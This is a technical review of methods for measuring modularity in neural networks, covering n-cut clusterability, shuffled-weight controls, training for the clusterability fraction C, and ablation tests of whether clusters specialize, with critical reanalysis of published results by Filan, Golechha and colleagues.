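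### Folding normalization into the weights

BatchNorm folds exactly into the weights, but LayerNorm and RMSNorm fold only partly. Their learned scales are fixed for each channel, so we can multiply them into the weights that the channel feeds into. Without this step, making a channel's scale ten times larger and those weights ten times smaller can change $C$ without changing the network's function. Golechha and colleagues don't describe folding these scales before computing $C$ in their language models.

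The division by the root mean square changes with every input, so no fixed weight can represent it. We could fold in its average, much as Baroni and colleagues do, to correct the typical scale of the edges. But the graph would still leave out the variation around that average, and that variation carries the information between clusters.

Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so we can fold it into the weights exactly. Doing so subtracts from each weight the average of all the weights leading into the same neuron, which can create new edges where weights were zero. Suppose four equal clusters have no weights between them, so that $C$ is 1. Folding in the mean can lower $C$ to as little as 0.75, when all the weights a neuron receives from its own cluster are equal. If those weights average to zero, $C$ stays at 1. The lower value is more accurate because the subtraction does connect the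 clusters.

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using RMSNorm in their weight-sparse transformers, which are language models trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so folding its learned scales into the weights leaves every zero weight at zero. The researchers also made the biases sparse.

Signals could still pass through RMSNorm in their models, because it divides by the root mean square. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they searched for a small circuit that could do the task while every neuron and attention channel outside it stayed frozen at its average. The circuit for choosing the right quotation mark to close a string has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Frozen components add only constants to the residual stream, so they can't send information about the input through RMSNorm. The circuits still performed well, so they didn't need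 such signals from the rest of the network. This evidence covers only these tasks, and it doesn't rule out signals passing through RMSNorm between parts of the same circuit.

### Normalizing each cluster separately

If the clusters are fixed in advance, a designer could compute a separate root mean square for each one, so that a change in A would no longer rescale B. The designer would also have to divide the residual stream among the clusters, since that is where most transformers apply normalization.

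Normalizing each cluster separately discards information about how large one cluster's activations are compared with another's. In the extreme case of one activation per cluster, every nonzero activation becomes 1 or −1. Ni and colleagues also show that dividing a layer into groups and normalizing each one strengthens the nonlinear effect of LayerNorm. Separate normalization therefore prevents clusters from influencing each other through normalization, but the weights would describe less of what happens inside each cluster.

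Some transformers already normalize parts of a layer separately. Kim and colleagues propose an architecture in which each attention head normalizes its own queries and keys, the vectors that determine which positions it attends to. They trained models with this architecture at sizes up to a billion parameters.

The same architecture also makes other connections harder to see in the weights. It normalizes the whole residual stream after every addition, and before each addition it removes the part of the new output that points in the stream's current direction. Computing that part requires summing over all channels, so each channel can affect every other one without a weight between them.

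## Comparing trained networks with shuffled copies

A low n-cut may only reflect how uneven a network's weights are. If a few strong connections are scattered at random among many weak ones, some groups of neurons will share strong connections by chance, and spectral clustering will find them. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with copies of itself with randomly shuffled weights. They call the raw n-cut absolute clusterability and the comparison with the copies relative clusterability.

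### How the control works

For a fully connected network, the procedure has five steps:

1. Put the entries of each weight matrix in random order. The copy keeps the same weights in every layer, including the same number of zeros, but they now connect different neurons.
2. Turn the copy into a weight graph, divide it into 12 clusters with the same algorithm as before, and compute its n-cut.
3. Repeat this until there are 50 copies.
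4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, add 1, and divide by 51. The result is a one-sided p-value.
5. Subtract the copies' average n-cut from the network's n-cut and divide by the copies' standard deviation. The result is the Z-score, which is negative if the network is more clusterable than its average copy.

For convolutional networks, they shuffle the edge strengths between channels instead.

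A network that is more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies has a p-value of 1/51, just under 0.02, because a network with randomly arranged weights would do this one time in 51.

Ordinary fully connected networks are usually more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and pruned 90 percent of the weights. The average n-cut was 8.88, against 9.18 for the shuffled copies. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, it was 8.35 against 9.25. All five networks trained without dropout and all five trained with it had a lower n-cut than every one of their copies.

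A small p-value can come with a small difference. ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, had an n-cut of 4.125, against 4.185 for its shuffled copies. That is only 1.4 percent lower, but the copies varied so little that the gap is about 60 standard deviations. Z-scores can also be misleading because the copies' scores don't always follow a bell curve. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same research, shows some distributions with two peaks and others with a long tail.

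### The regularizer experiment

Filan and colleagues tested their regularizer only on the small digit networks. Computing eigenvalues for larger networks took too long, largely because of a coding problem they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. They trained ten networks with the regularizer and ten without it, and compared each with its shuffled copies before and after pruning.

| Regularizer | Pruned | n-cut | Shuffled copies (mean ± standard deviation) | Networks that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
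|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 ± 0.03 | 2 of 10 | 0.957 |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 ± 0.23 | 1 of 10 | 0.959 |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 ± 0.12 | 4 of 10 | 0.934 |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 ± 0.20 | 7 of 10 | 0.896 |

Filan and colleagues describe regularized networks as "more clusterable both in absolute and relative terms". This is true of the pruned networks, but the unpruned ones were more clusterable only in absolute terms. Without pruning, the regularizer lowered the networks' n-cut by 1.09 and the average for their shuffled copies by 1.90. Most of these regularized networks would have scored better with their weights in random order. Filan (2024) repeats the table and the summary unchanged in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*.

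The likely reason is that the regularizer made the weights more uneven. The incoming-norm constraint doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector but not how evenly the weight is spread. A vector of 64 equal weights can have the same length as one with a single large weight and 63 zeros.

The pruned networks give better evidence that the regularizer changed how the weights are arranged. The gap between the networks' scores and their copies' scores grew from 0.32 to 0.80. But the copies' scores fell by 1.12 and the networks' by 1.60, so we would expect about 70 percent of the improvement from the sizes of the weights alone. The counts of 7 and 4 networks are weak evidence by themselves, because if the regularizer had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would arise about 18 percent of the time.

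Another method in the same paper changes the arrangement much more. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and all other weights between hidden neurons by 0.6. This raised the share of weight between hidden layers that fell within tag groups from 10 percent to about 46 percent. After ordinary training on MNIST, the n-cut was 8.72, against 10.07 for the shuffled copies. After pruning, it was 5.75 against 9.20. Every network had a lower n-cut than all its copies, with no loss of accuracy.

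These groups had nothing to do with the task when they were created. Training may have given them separate functions later, but the shuffle control shows only that the weights aren't arranged at random.

Neither method worked well on convolutional networks, and Filan lists a better regularizer as future work.

### When the shuffled copies look more modular

In some experiments, the shuffled copies scored far better than the trained networks. Among fully connected networks, the gap was largest with an L1 penalty, a training penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values that pushes many weights towards zero.

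| Network and task | Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | None | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L1 | No | 9.06 | 6.50 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L1 | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | L1 | Yes | 9.94 | 4.59 |
| Fully connected, polynomials | L1 | Yes | 6.67 | 8.47 |
| VGG (a convolutional network), CIFAR-10 | None | No | 8.19 | 3.82 |
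| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L2 | Yes | 8.70 | 1.73 |

In the pruned L1 networks trained on MNIST, an average of 84 percent of a cluster's edge weight leaves the cluster, compared with 23 percent in their shuffled copies. The copies don't perform any task, so their better scores can't reflect separate functions.

A small example, derived here, shows how this can happen. A weight matrix with ten inputs and ten outputs has only four nonzero weights, all equal to 1, which connect each of two inputs to the same two outputs. If we leave out the unconnected neurons, as Filan and colleagues do, the best two-way n-cut is 1, which is the chance level. In about 97 percent of shuffles, the four connections form at least two disconnected pieces, and the n-cut is zero. The original network scores as less modular than nearly all its copies because its weights are concentrated on a few neurons, while the copies' weights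 are scattered.

The L1 results may have the same explanation, with shuffling sparse weights cutting off small groups, but this is an inference. Filan and colleagues don't explain the anomaly or report the sizes of the clusters in the shuffled copies. They write only that L1 and L2 penalties have irregular effects, sometimes producing "spuriously clusterable networks" and sometimes "remarkably unclusterable" ones.

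Zhang and Rohe offer some support by proving that sparse random graphs contain many small groups with low cut scores. Their proof assumes that each edge forms independently of the others, which is nearly true of a shuffled matrix but much less true of a trained one.

But the explanation is wrong if it means groups with no other connections. After 90 percent pruning, a pixel in these networks still has about 26 connections on average, and the chance that shuffling leaves a given pixel with one or none is below one in ten billion. The unpenalized networks in the table's first row had the same share of weights removed, but their shuffled copies scored 9.18, so zeros alone can't produce a score of 2.72.

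A weaker version is more plausible. The L1 penalty probably leaves a few large weights and many tiny ones, even among those that survive pruning. After shuffling, a large weight usually joins two neurons that have no other large weights, so the pair is almost cut off from the rest of the network. If the connection within a pair is 1.5 times as strong as all the pair's other connections combined, a quarter of the two neurons' total edge weight leaves the pair, counting the connection between them once for each neuron. Eleven such pairs, with the rest of the network as the twelfth cluster, would give an n-cut of about 2.75. This version also applies to the unpruned networks in the table, which have few or no weights of exactly zero.

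Any explanation must also account for the polynomial networks, which are an exception. They computed 512 polynomials of two inputs, and when trained with L1 and pruning, all five scored as more modular than their shuffled copies. One possible reason is that both inputs matter, whereas many MNIST pixels are nearly always blank. An L1 penalty can shrink the weights from blank pixels to near zero, and shuffling then spreads the remaining weights over those pixels again. This would fit with the milder anomaly on Fashion-MNIST, since clothing fills more of the image than a digit does.

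One could test this by listing the copies' cluster sizes, or by adding a weak edge between every pair of neurons before clustering. If small, nearly disconnected groups of neurons are responsible, the added edges should worsen the copies' scores much more than the trained network's.

For the same reason, we can't conclude much from the fact that the unpruned regularized networks scored as less clusterable than their shuffled copies. The trained networks' weights may not form useful clusters, or the copies may contain small groups that make the comparison too strict.

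### Shuffling only the weights that survive pruning

Pruning determines which neurons are connected, and that pattern, or topology, might explain a low n-cut whatever the sizes of the remaining weights. To check, Filan and colleagues made copies in which they shuffled only the nonzero weights within each matrix. This keeps the zeros in place, so the topology doesn't change.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* plots results for a few representative networks, all of which were more clusterable than their topology alone would suggest. Its full results are more mixed. They cover ten pruned networks of each kind, divided into four clusters and compared with 320 shuffled copies.

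| Task | Dropout | Beat all ordinary shuffles | Beat all topology-preserving shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

For Fashion-MNIST without dropout, every network was more clusterable than its ordinary shuffles, but none was more clusterable than all the shuffles that kept its topology. Most of these networks' unusual clusterability may therefore come from which weights pruning removed. A network with few connections between clusters really is easier to cut, so this isn't a flaw in itself. But on MNIST without dropout, keeping the topology made the shuffled copies less clusterable on average, so pruning doesn't reliably remove the weights whose loss makes a network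 easier to cut.

Every p-value in these tables equals 1/321 plus a multiple of 10/321. This is what we would see if the 320 copies were really 32 different copies, each counted ten times. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/33, or about 0.03, instead of 0.003. The paper doesn't mention this pattern. Its main results use separate sets of copies, which may not have the same problem.

The CIFAR-10 networks show that a network can score worse than its shuffled copies even without an L1 penalty. Before pruning, all ten networks trained without dropout scored worse than every one of their shuffled copies, and five still did after pruning. These networks were fully connected and classified only about 42 percent of test images correctly.

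Topology-preserving shuffles could also help explain the L1 anomaly. If the anomaly arises because shuffling moves weights onto neurons that pruning had disconnected, these copies should score much closer to the trained network's 10.06. If they also score near 2.72, the uneven sizes of the surviving weights must be enough to cause it. Filan and colleagues don't report this comparison for L1 networks.

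### Clusters that follow the layers

Using a number of clusters other than 12 makes little difference unless the number is very small. When Filan and colleagues used 4, 7 or 10 clusters on pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, the trained network had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies in 116 of 120 comparisons. With two clusters, this happened in none of 40 comparisons, and the networks and their copies had almost the same n-cuts, between 0.31 and 0.34.

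We can explain this tie, and roughly predict the score, if the two clusters simply follow the layers. The networks have 784 pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. After 90 percent pruning, about 20,070 weights remain in the first matrix, 6,554 in each of the next three and 256 in the last. Suppose the pixels and the first hidden layer form one cluster, and everything after them forms the other. Only the second matrix crosses. If the surviving weights are equally large on average in every matrix, then

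$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{6554}{46694}+\frac{6554}{33282}\approx0.34.$$

Shuffling a matrix doesn't change its total weight, so this division has the same n-cut in every copy. Filan and colleagues don't report which neurons were in each cluster, so the explanation is an inference, but it fits the numbers well.

This result may not hold for every task. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, 18 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks did score as more clusterable than all their shuffled copies when divided into two clusters. Ten of the 20 networks had no dropout, and only one of those ten beat its copies when divided into four clusters.

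Following the layers becomes more rewarding as networks get deeper. Imagine a plain network with 48 layers of neurons and equal total weight in every matrix, divided into 12 clusters of four consecutive layers. Each of the ten middle clusters has three weight matrices inside it and one at each end, so a quarter of its edge weight leaves. For the first and last clusters the share is one seventh. The n-cut is

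$$10\times\frac14+2\times\frac17\approx2.8,$$

compared with 11 for an even network divided without regard to layers. Yet every neuron may connect to every neuron in the next layer. These clusters are successive stages of one calculation, so each depends entirely on the stage before it, and switching any of them off stops the whole network.

Real deep networks have more complicated connections, but depth probably accounts for much of their low n-cuts. Inception-V3, an ImageNet network with parallel branches built into its design, had a low n-cut of 2.91, but its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, only about 1 percent higher. The shuffle control works well here because it discounts apparent modularity that comes from depth or built-in structure.

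### Memorizing random labels

Filan and colleagues hypothesized that clusterability comes from different parts of a network computing different things. In some experiments, they tested a simpler possibility, that training produces clusters regardless of what the network learns. For these, they trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels from 0 to 9, so there was no pattern to find. The figures below are for pruned networks divided into 12 clusters.

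| Experiment | Dropout | Training accuracy | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 images, standard training | No | 10% | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 images, standard training | Yes | 10% | 9.31 | 9.32 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 images, 1,000 passes | No | 10% | 9.33 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 images, 1,000 passes | Yes | 10% | 9.30 | 9.31 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 images, 200 passes | No | 100% | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
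| 3,000 images, 200 passes | Yes | 21% | 8.82 | 8.98 | 6 of 10 |

With 60,000 images, the networks did no better than guessing, and they were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Gradient descent and pruning therefore don't create relative clusterability by themselves. With 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks memorized every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

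The earlier results were a little less clear. With four clusters, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* found that 3 of 10 dropout networks scored as more modular than all their shuffled copies after 1,000 passes, although the networks had learned nothing. The paper calls that experiment somewhat ambiguous.

The memorizing networks are evidence against treating relative clusterability as a sign of separate functions. Random labels have no natural sub-tasks, such as recognizing a curve that several digits share, yet the gap between these networks and their shuffled copies was 0.41, larger than the 0.30 for networks that had learned real digits.

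Each cluster may have memorized its own share of the images. Switching off a cluster and checking which images the network no longer labels correctly would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a test. Without it, the safest reading is that successful learning arranges weights in a non-random way, and can do so even when the task has no obvious parts. Tasks built from two separate images allow a more direct test because their parts are known in advance.

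### Which degenerate solutions a shuffle can expose

Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights in each layer but changes which neurons they belong to. Comparing a network with its shuffled copies can therefore show when a good score comes from uneven weights or from the layers. But many degenerate solutions depend on which neurons have which weights, so a network with one of these can easily score better than its copies.

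Rescaling can lower a network's n-cut without changing its function. In a ReLU network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 100 outputs, where every weight is 1, shuffling changes nothing, so the network ties with all its shuffled copies. Now suppose the incoming weights of half the hidden neurons are multiplied by 3 and their outgoing weights are divided by 3, and the reverse is done to the other half. The function stays the same, but the two-way n-cut drops to 0.2 for the partition that groups the inputs with the first half and the outputs with the second.

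Shuffling scatters strong and weak connections throughout the copies of this rescaled network. A standard estimate for random matrices puts the copies' second eigenvalue at about 0.86, which is a lower bound on their two-way n-cut. The rescaled network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, although it is no more modular than it was before rescaling.

A fairer test would rescale each neuron's incoming weights to the same length before shuffling. In this example, rescaling makes all the weights within each matrix equal again, so the network scores the same as its shuffled copies. The copies also need rescaling after the shuffle, because shuffling gives their neurons' incoming weights slightly different lengths. Without rescaling, some of the relative clusterability of ordinary networks, including those that memorized random labels, could come from differences in scale between neurons.

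For a network with one hidden layer, we could also shuffle each hidden neuron's incoming weights among themselves, and do the same with its outgoing weights. Each neuron keeps its scale, so the rescaled network would score the same as its shuffled copies without any reset.

Whether shuffling exposes padding with dead neurons depends on how the weight is spread. One of the padded all-ones networks had a single dead neuron per cluster, with weights of 18, and an n-cut of 0.1. If we shuffle it, the four large weights fall into separate groups about 72 percent of the time, and the copy also scores 0.2 or lower, so the control would correctly make us suspicious. The version with eighteen dead neurons per cluster and weights of 1 has the same n-cut, but its copies would score roughly 0.6, because its padding depends on many small weights all pointing to the right cluster and shuffling breaks that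 pattern. Deleting the dead neurons first would solve the problem for both versions.

Small cut-off groups can bias the comparison in either direction. In a dense network, shuffling reconnects them, so a trained network with eleven such groups would score zero, which is better than any of its shuffled copies. The near-zero networks that Filan and colleagues retrained might well have passed for this reason. When only a few weights are large, shuffling can create nearly cut-off groups in the copies and make the trained network look worse than it is.

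Influence through biases and normalization layers is missing from the graphs of both the network and its copies, so the comparison can't reveal it.

Comparing a network with shuffled copies also can't detect idle or duplicate clusters. Suppose a network's hidden layers consist of four blocks with no weights between them. Shuffling places weights between the blocks, so the original scores as much more modular than its copies. The same gap appears whether the four blocks compute different functions, all compute the same function, or include only one that affects the output.

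## Switching clusters off in networks trained for clusterability

Golechha and colleagues tested the function of clusters directly, by switching them off in networks trained for the clusterability fraction $C$. In February 2025 they reported that the clusters specialize. In the third version of their paper, from July 2025, they instead conclude that the clusters are no more specialized than arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks, although the networks trained for clusterability do have smaller circuits.

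### Training for $C$

The training loss rewards $C$ directly:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\sum_u C_u,$$

where $u$ runs over the weight matrices that should form clusters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. The February version, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, gives $\lambda$ as 40 in the main text and as 20 in the list of settings for the image networks. Either value is large. A network that guesses among ten classes has a task loss of about 2.3, while raising $C$ from 0.25 to 1 in a single matrix lowers the total loss by 15 at $\lambda=20$. Early in training, the network gains far more from forming blocks than from learning to classify anything.

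Their CIFAR-10 network has one convolutional layer, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs. The clustered matrix is the one between the two hidden layers, and each of the four clusters has 16 neurons on either side of it. If $C$ were exactly 1, the class scores would be

$$\text{scores}(x)=\sum_{b=1}^{4}V_b\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_b\,h_b(x)\big),$$

where $h_b(x)$ holds block $b$'s activations in the first hidden layer, $W_b$ its internal weights and $V_b$ its weights to the outputs. Every block can draw on the whole image and vote on all ten classes. The network is then four small classifiers that share a convolutional layer and add up their scores, and nothing in the formula requires them to handle different classes.

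The method also worked on transformers, at least as far as the score goes. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 perfectly with $C$ close to 1 in every matrix. In GPT-2 Small, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, they trained each MLP matrix separately until $C$ stopped rising or performance began to suffer. The input matrices reached higher values than the output matrices in every layer except the first. For Pythia-70m they tried several numbers of clusters:

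| Clusters | Chance level | $C$ before fine-tuning | $C$ after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Ordinary networks score close to chance. Spectral clustering of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network found a two-way division with a $C$ of about 0.6, but that may also be close to chance, because the chance level of $1/k$ assumes clusters of equal size. If the weights were arranged randomly and the clusters held 72 and 28 percent of the neurons on each side, $C$ would be $0.72^2+0.28^2\approx0.60$.

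### Two ways to switch clusters off

Golechha and colleagues use two interventions. An ON-intervention sets the activations of all clusters but one to zero. If the network still recognizes trucks, the remaining cluster is sufficient for recognizing them. An OFF-intervention sets the activations of only one cluster to zero. If the network then stops recognizing trucks, that cluster is necessary for recognizing them.

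The two tests together can distinguish several arrangements that have the same $C$. In idealized form, they would give these results:

| What the clusters do | One cluster on | One cluster off |
|---|---|---|
| Each handles its own classes | Works for those classes only | Fails on those classes only |
| One does all the work | The working cluster succeeds on everything, the others on nothing | Total failure or no change |
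| All do the same work | Each succeeds on everything | No change |
| All depend on each other | Poor performance everywhere | Damage to many classes |

The February results on CIFAR-10 looked like the first row. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another for deer. A third mainly recognized ships but also helped with airplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggested that the common feature might be a pointed front, such as a nose or beak.

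These results included no ordinary network for comparison. The third version adds one, divided into four arbitrary clusters, which also specialize by class. Neurons in a fully connected layer have no meaningful order, so dividing an ordinary layer into consecutive blocks groups its neurons effectively at random. If random groups also specialize by class, a truck cluster in the network trained for $C$ is no evidence that the training separated anything.

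### Why arbitrary groups can look specialized

The test itself could partly explain why a random quarter of a network appears to specialize in deer. Accuracy on deer images measures only how many of those images the network labels "deer", and ignores other images that it mislabels as deer.

In a hypothetical network with four clusters, three clusters together score all ten classes correctly, except that the deer score is always 10 points too low. The fourth cluster only adds 10 points to the deer score on every image, so the full network classifies every image correctly. With only the fourth cluster on, the network classifies every image as a deer, so its accuracy is 100 percent on deer and zero on everything else. With only the fourth cluster off, it almost never predicts deer. Both tests suggest that the fourth cluster specializes in deer, but its output is the same for every image and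 carries no information about whether the image shows a deer.

Real clusters are unlikely to be this extreme. But ReLU activations are never negative, so a cluster usually makes some average contribution to each class score, and setting its activations to zero removes that average along with any information they carry. Counting false positives would expose the fake specialist, because it labels ships as deer too. So would fixing its activations at their average instead of zero, because the network's answers would not change.

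The February version reports that the clustered network is over 95 percent accurate on every CIFAR-10 class. A network with a single convolutional layer normally does far worse than that on new CIFAR-10 photographs, so the figure was probably measured on training images. If so, switching clusters off may show which cluster helped to memorize an image rather than which one recognizes trucks in general.

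### Results for language models

The comparisons with ordinary networks came out as follows.

| Network | Trained for $C$ | Ordinary network, arbitrary clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image network | Clusters specialize by class | Clusters specialize by class |
| Gemma, chemistry data | No specialization | No specialization |
| GPT-2 Small, share of samples said to rely on all four clusters | About 1 percent | About 30 percent |

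Only GPT-2 shows a clear difference, and its meaning depends on which of the paper's two descriptions of the measurement one follows. Golechha and colleagues took samples that the model predicted correctly with every cluster on, tested them with each cluster on alone, and sorted them by a number $N$ from 1 to 4. The main text treats $N$ as the number of clusters a sample needs. In the appendix's step-by-step description of the counting procedure, $N$ is the number of clusters that fail when they are on alone.

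The two readings conflict most at $N=1$, where the trained model has more samples than the ordinary one. In the main text's reading, one cluster is enough for these samples, which would be compatible with specialists. In the appendix's reading, only one cluster fails, so each of the other three can handle the sample by itself, which is duplication and nearly the opposite of specialization. A sample that belongs to a single specialist would have $N=3$ in this reading, because the other three clusters would fail. The third version doesn't resolve the conflict. The appendix is probably the better guide, since it describes how the numbers were obtained.

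Even the drop from 30 percent to 1 percent could occur without specialization. Switching off three of the four clusters on both sides of the image network's 64-by-64 layer removes three quarters of each remaining neuron's inputs in the ordinary network. It removes almost none in the network trained for clusterability, because neurons there have hardly any connections to other clusters. Clusters in that network should therefore do better alone even if all four do the same work. The OFF-intervention, which removes less of the network, gave a smaller difference of about 10 percentage points in the share of samples that depend on all four clusters.

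GPT-2's attention layers also keep working when clusters are switched off, since only the MLP matrices have clusters. Some words are easy to predict from attention alone, so any cluster would appear sufficient to predict them. Switching off all four clusters at once would identify these samples, which should not count as evidence that any cluster is sufficient.

For the modular addition transformer, Golechha and colleagues instead examined the learned algorithm. Ordinary networks solve this task by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies. The number embeddings of the transformer trained for clusterability had a very similar frequency pattern, so the researchers infer that it learned the same algorithm. If so, the training raised $C$ from near chance to nearly 1 without changing how the network calculates. Different clusters could still handle different frequencies, but the embeddings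 can't show this because they reveal only which frequencies the whole network uses.

### From "aids interpretability" to no added specialization

The work began as a four-page workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024). The researchers trained small image networks for one pass through the data, used spectral clustering to find clusters in a layer, and trained for ten more passes with an "enmeshment loss". The networks reached a clusterability score of 0.99 and performed about as well as before. From the ON and OFF tests, Golechha and colleagues concluded that the clusters learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for CIFAR-10 classes. In the abstract published with the workshop listing, they also said that the method could make networks easier to control.

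Their 2024 score also had a weakness that the later $C$ doesn't share. The published formula divides the sum of the weights inside clusters by the sum of all weights, without squares or absolute values, so positive and negative weights can cancel. For example, a layer could have two clusters, each with one input and one output, with weights of 1 and 1 inside the clusters and 1 and −1 between them. The formula gives $2/2=1$, a perfect score, although the weights between clusters are as strong as those inside. $C$ for the same layer is 0.5, the chance level. It is unclear whether the code used absolute values, which would have prevented the cancellation.

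The February 2025 version replaced the score with $C$, fixed the clusters in advance and added the transformers. It kept the conclusion that clusters specialize and supported the claim about interpretability with two theoretical arguments, both of which are weak.

A ReLU network behaves linearly within regions of input space, each corresponding to a pattern of active and inactive neurons. Golechha and colleagues conclude that a modular layer has far fewer possible patterns than an ordinary one, but they add the patterns of the layer's separate blocks, and the patterns of independent blocks multiply. For example, three neurons, each with its own separate input, can be on or off in $2\times2\times2=8$ combinations, not $2+2+2=6$.

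The other argument is that splitting a layer into blocks leaves room for fewer features, which a network can store as nearly perpendicular directions in the layer's activations. Golechha and colleagues estimate that a layer of $n$ neurons has room for about $e^n$ features, but that four blocks have room for only $4e^{n/4}$. The lower figure holds if every feature lies within one block, but a block-shaped weight matrix doesn't guarantee that, since a feature can still combine activations from several blocks. The estimate therefore assumes the functional separation that training for $C$ was supposed to produce.

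The third version, dated 25 July 2025, has a more neutral title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, and drops the claim of added specialization. The next day, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the preprint of the workshop paper. They deserve credit for running the missing comparison and changing their conclusion. The change shows that the method easily produced high scores and convincing pictures of specialized clusters, and that only a comparison with an ordinary network showed how little these meant.

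### Are the circuits really smaller?

The claim about smaller circuits remained in all three versions. A circuit here is the part of the network that one class needs. Golechha and colleagues find it by repeatedly deleting connections that contribute nothing to performance on that class. They then measure its size as a fraction of the whole network's parameters.

On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61.25 percent more parameters than those in the clustered one, and the excess ranged from 33 to 90 percent across the ten classes. On MNIST, the excess averaged about 38 percent and ranged from 8 to 68 percent.

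The 61.25 percent figure is the same in the 2024 paper and the later versions, although the score and the choice of clusters changed in between. It probably comes from the original networks. The 2024 paper doesn't mention repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how much the difference would vary between pairs of networks.

Training for $C$ shrinks the weights between clusters almost to zero, so pruning can delete them with almost no effect on performance. This could also explain the smaller circuits, because they would be smaller even if the clusters' functions were as mixed as before.

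Golechha and colleagues argue that these lost connections are too few to matter. They count 1,024 weights between clusters in a network of 271,424 parameters. But 1,024 is the number of weights *inside* the clusters: four blocks of $16\times16$. The layer has 4,096 weights, so the number between clusters is

$$4096-1024=3072.$$

The total is also slightly off, because the listed layers add up to 267,312. Neither correction seems to weaken the argument much, since 3,072 weights are still only 1.15 percent of the network.

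The bigger problem is comparing the weights between clusters with the whole network rather than with the circuits, which are tiny. The scale on Golechha and colleagues' 2024 chart of CIFAR-10 circuits ends at 1 percent of the network, or about 2,670 parameters. There are more weights than that between clusters.

Suppose a circuit in the ordinary network has 2,670 parameters. With the average advantage, its clustered counterpart has about 1,660, or roughly 1,010 fewer. If the ordinary circuit uses a third of the 3,072 weights between clusters, removing those weights accounts for the entire difference. For a circuit half as large, a sixth would be enough. Even the mistaken count of 1,024 weights between clusters would be just enough to account for the larger circuit's difference, if that circuit used nearly all of them.

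This calculation shows only that lost connections could explain the result. To find out whether they do, one could count each circuit's parameters layer by layer. If the circuits are smaller only in the clustered matrix, lost connections are probably the explanation. If they are also smaller in the large matrix before it, which holds 98 percent of the network's parameters, something else must be contributing. As another control, one could train a network to shrink 3,072 weights chosen at random from the same layer, without regard to blocks, and measure its circuits.

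That control would probably produce smaller circuits as well. Gao and colleagues compared a weight-sparse transformer with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss, and the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Sparsity produced this reduction without dividing the network into clusters. Smaller circuits help anyone studying them by hand, but they aren't evidence of separate modules.

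### Comparing clusters with random groups

In an earlier study, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) examined image networks that were not trained for clusterability. They found clusters of neurons by spectral clustering, split them by layer, and compared each piece with a control set of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

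For each group, they cut all connections into and out of its neurons. They used the drop in overall accuracy to measure how important the group is, and the gap between the most and least affected classes to measure how specific the damage is.

They summarize each comparison with two numbers. The Fisher statistic is high when unusually many clusters rank near the top among their random groups, and chance gives 0.98. The effect measure describes the typical cluster, where 1 means equal to random groups and 1.05 means about 10 percent higher. These are the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

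| Network | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Class-specific damage: Fisher | Class-specific damage: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

Clusters were very important more often than chance would predict, but in three of the five networks the typical cluster was less important than a random group. The damage was rarely class-specific, and in all five networks typical clusters were less specific than random groups. The VGG trained on CIFAR-10 was a partial exception, since a few of its clusters were highly specific, though many were not. Filan similarly writes in his dissertation that only some of the groups found by clustering are important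 and coherent.

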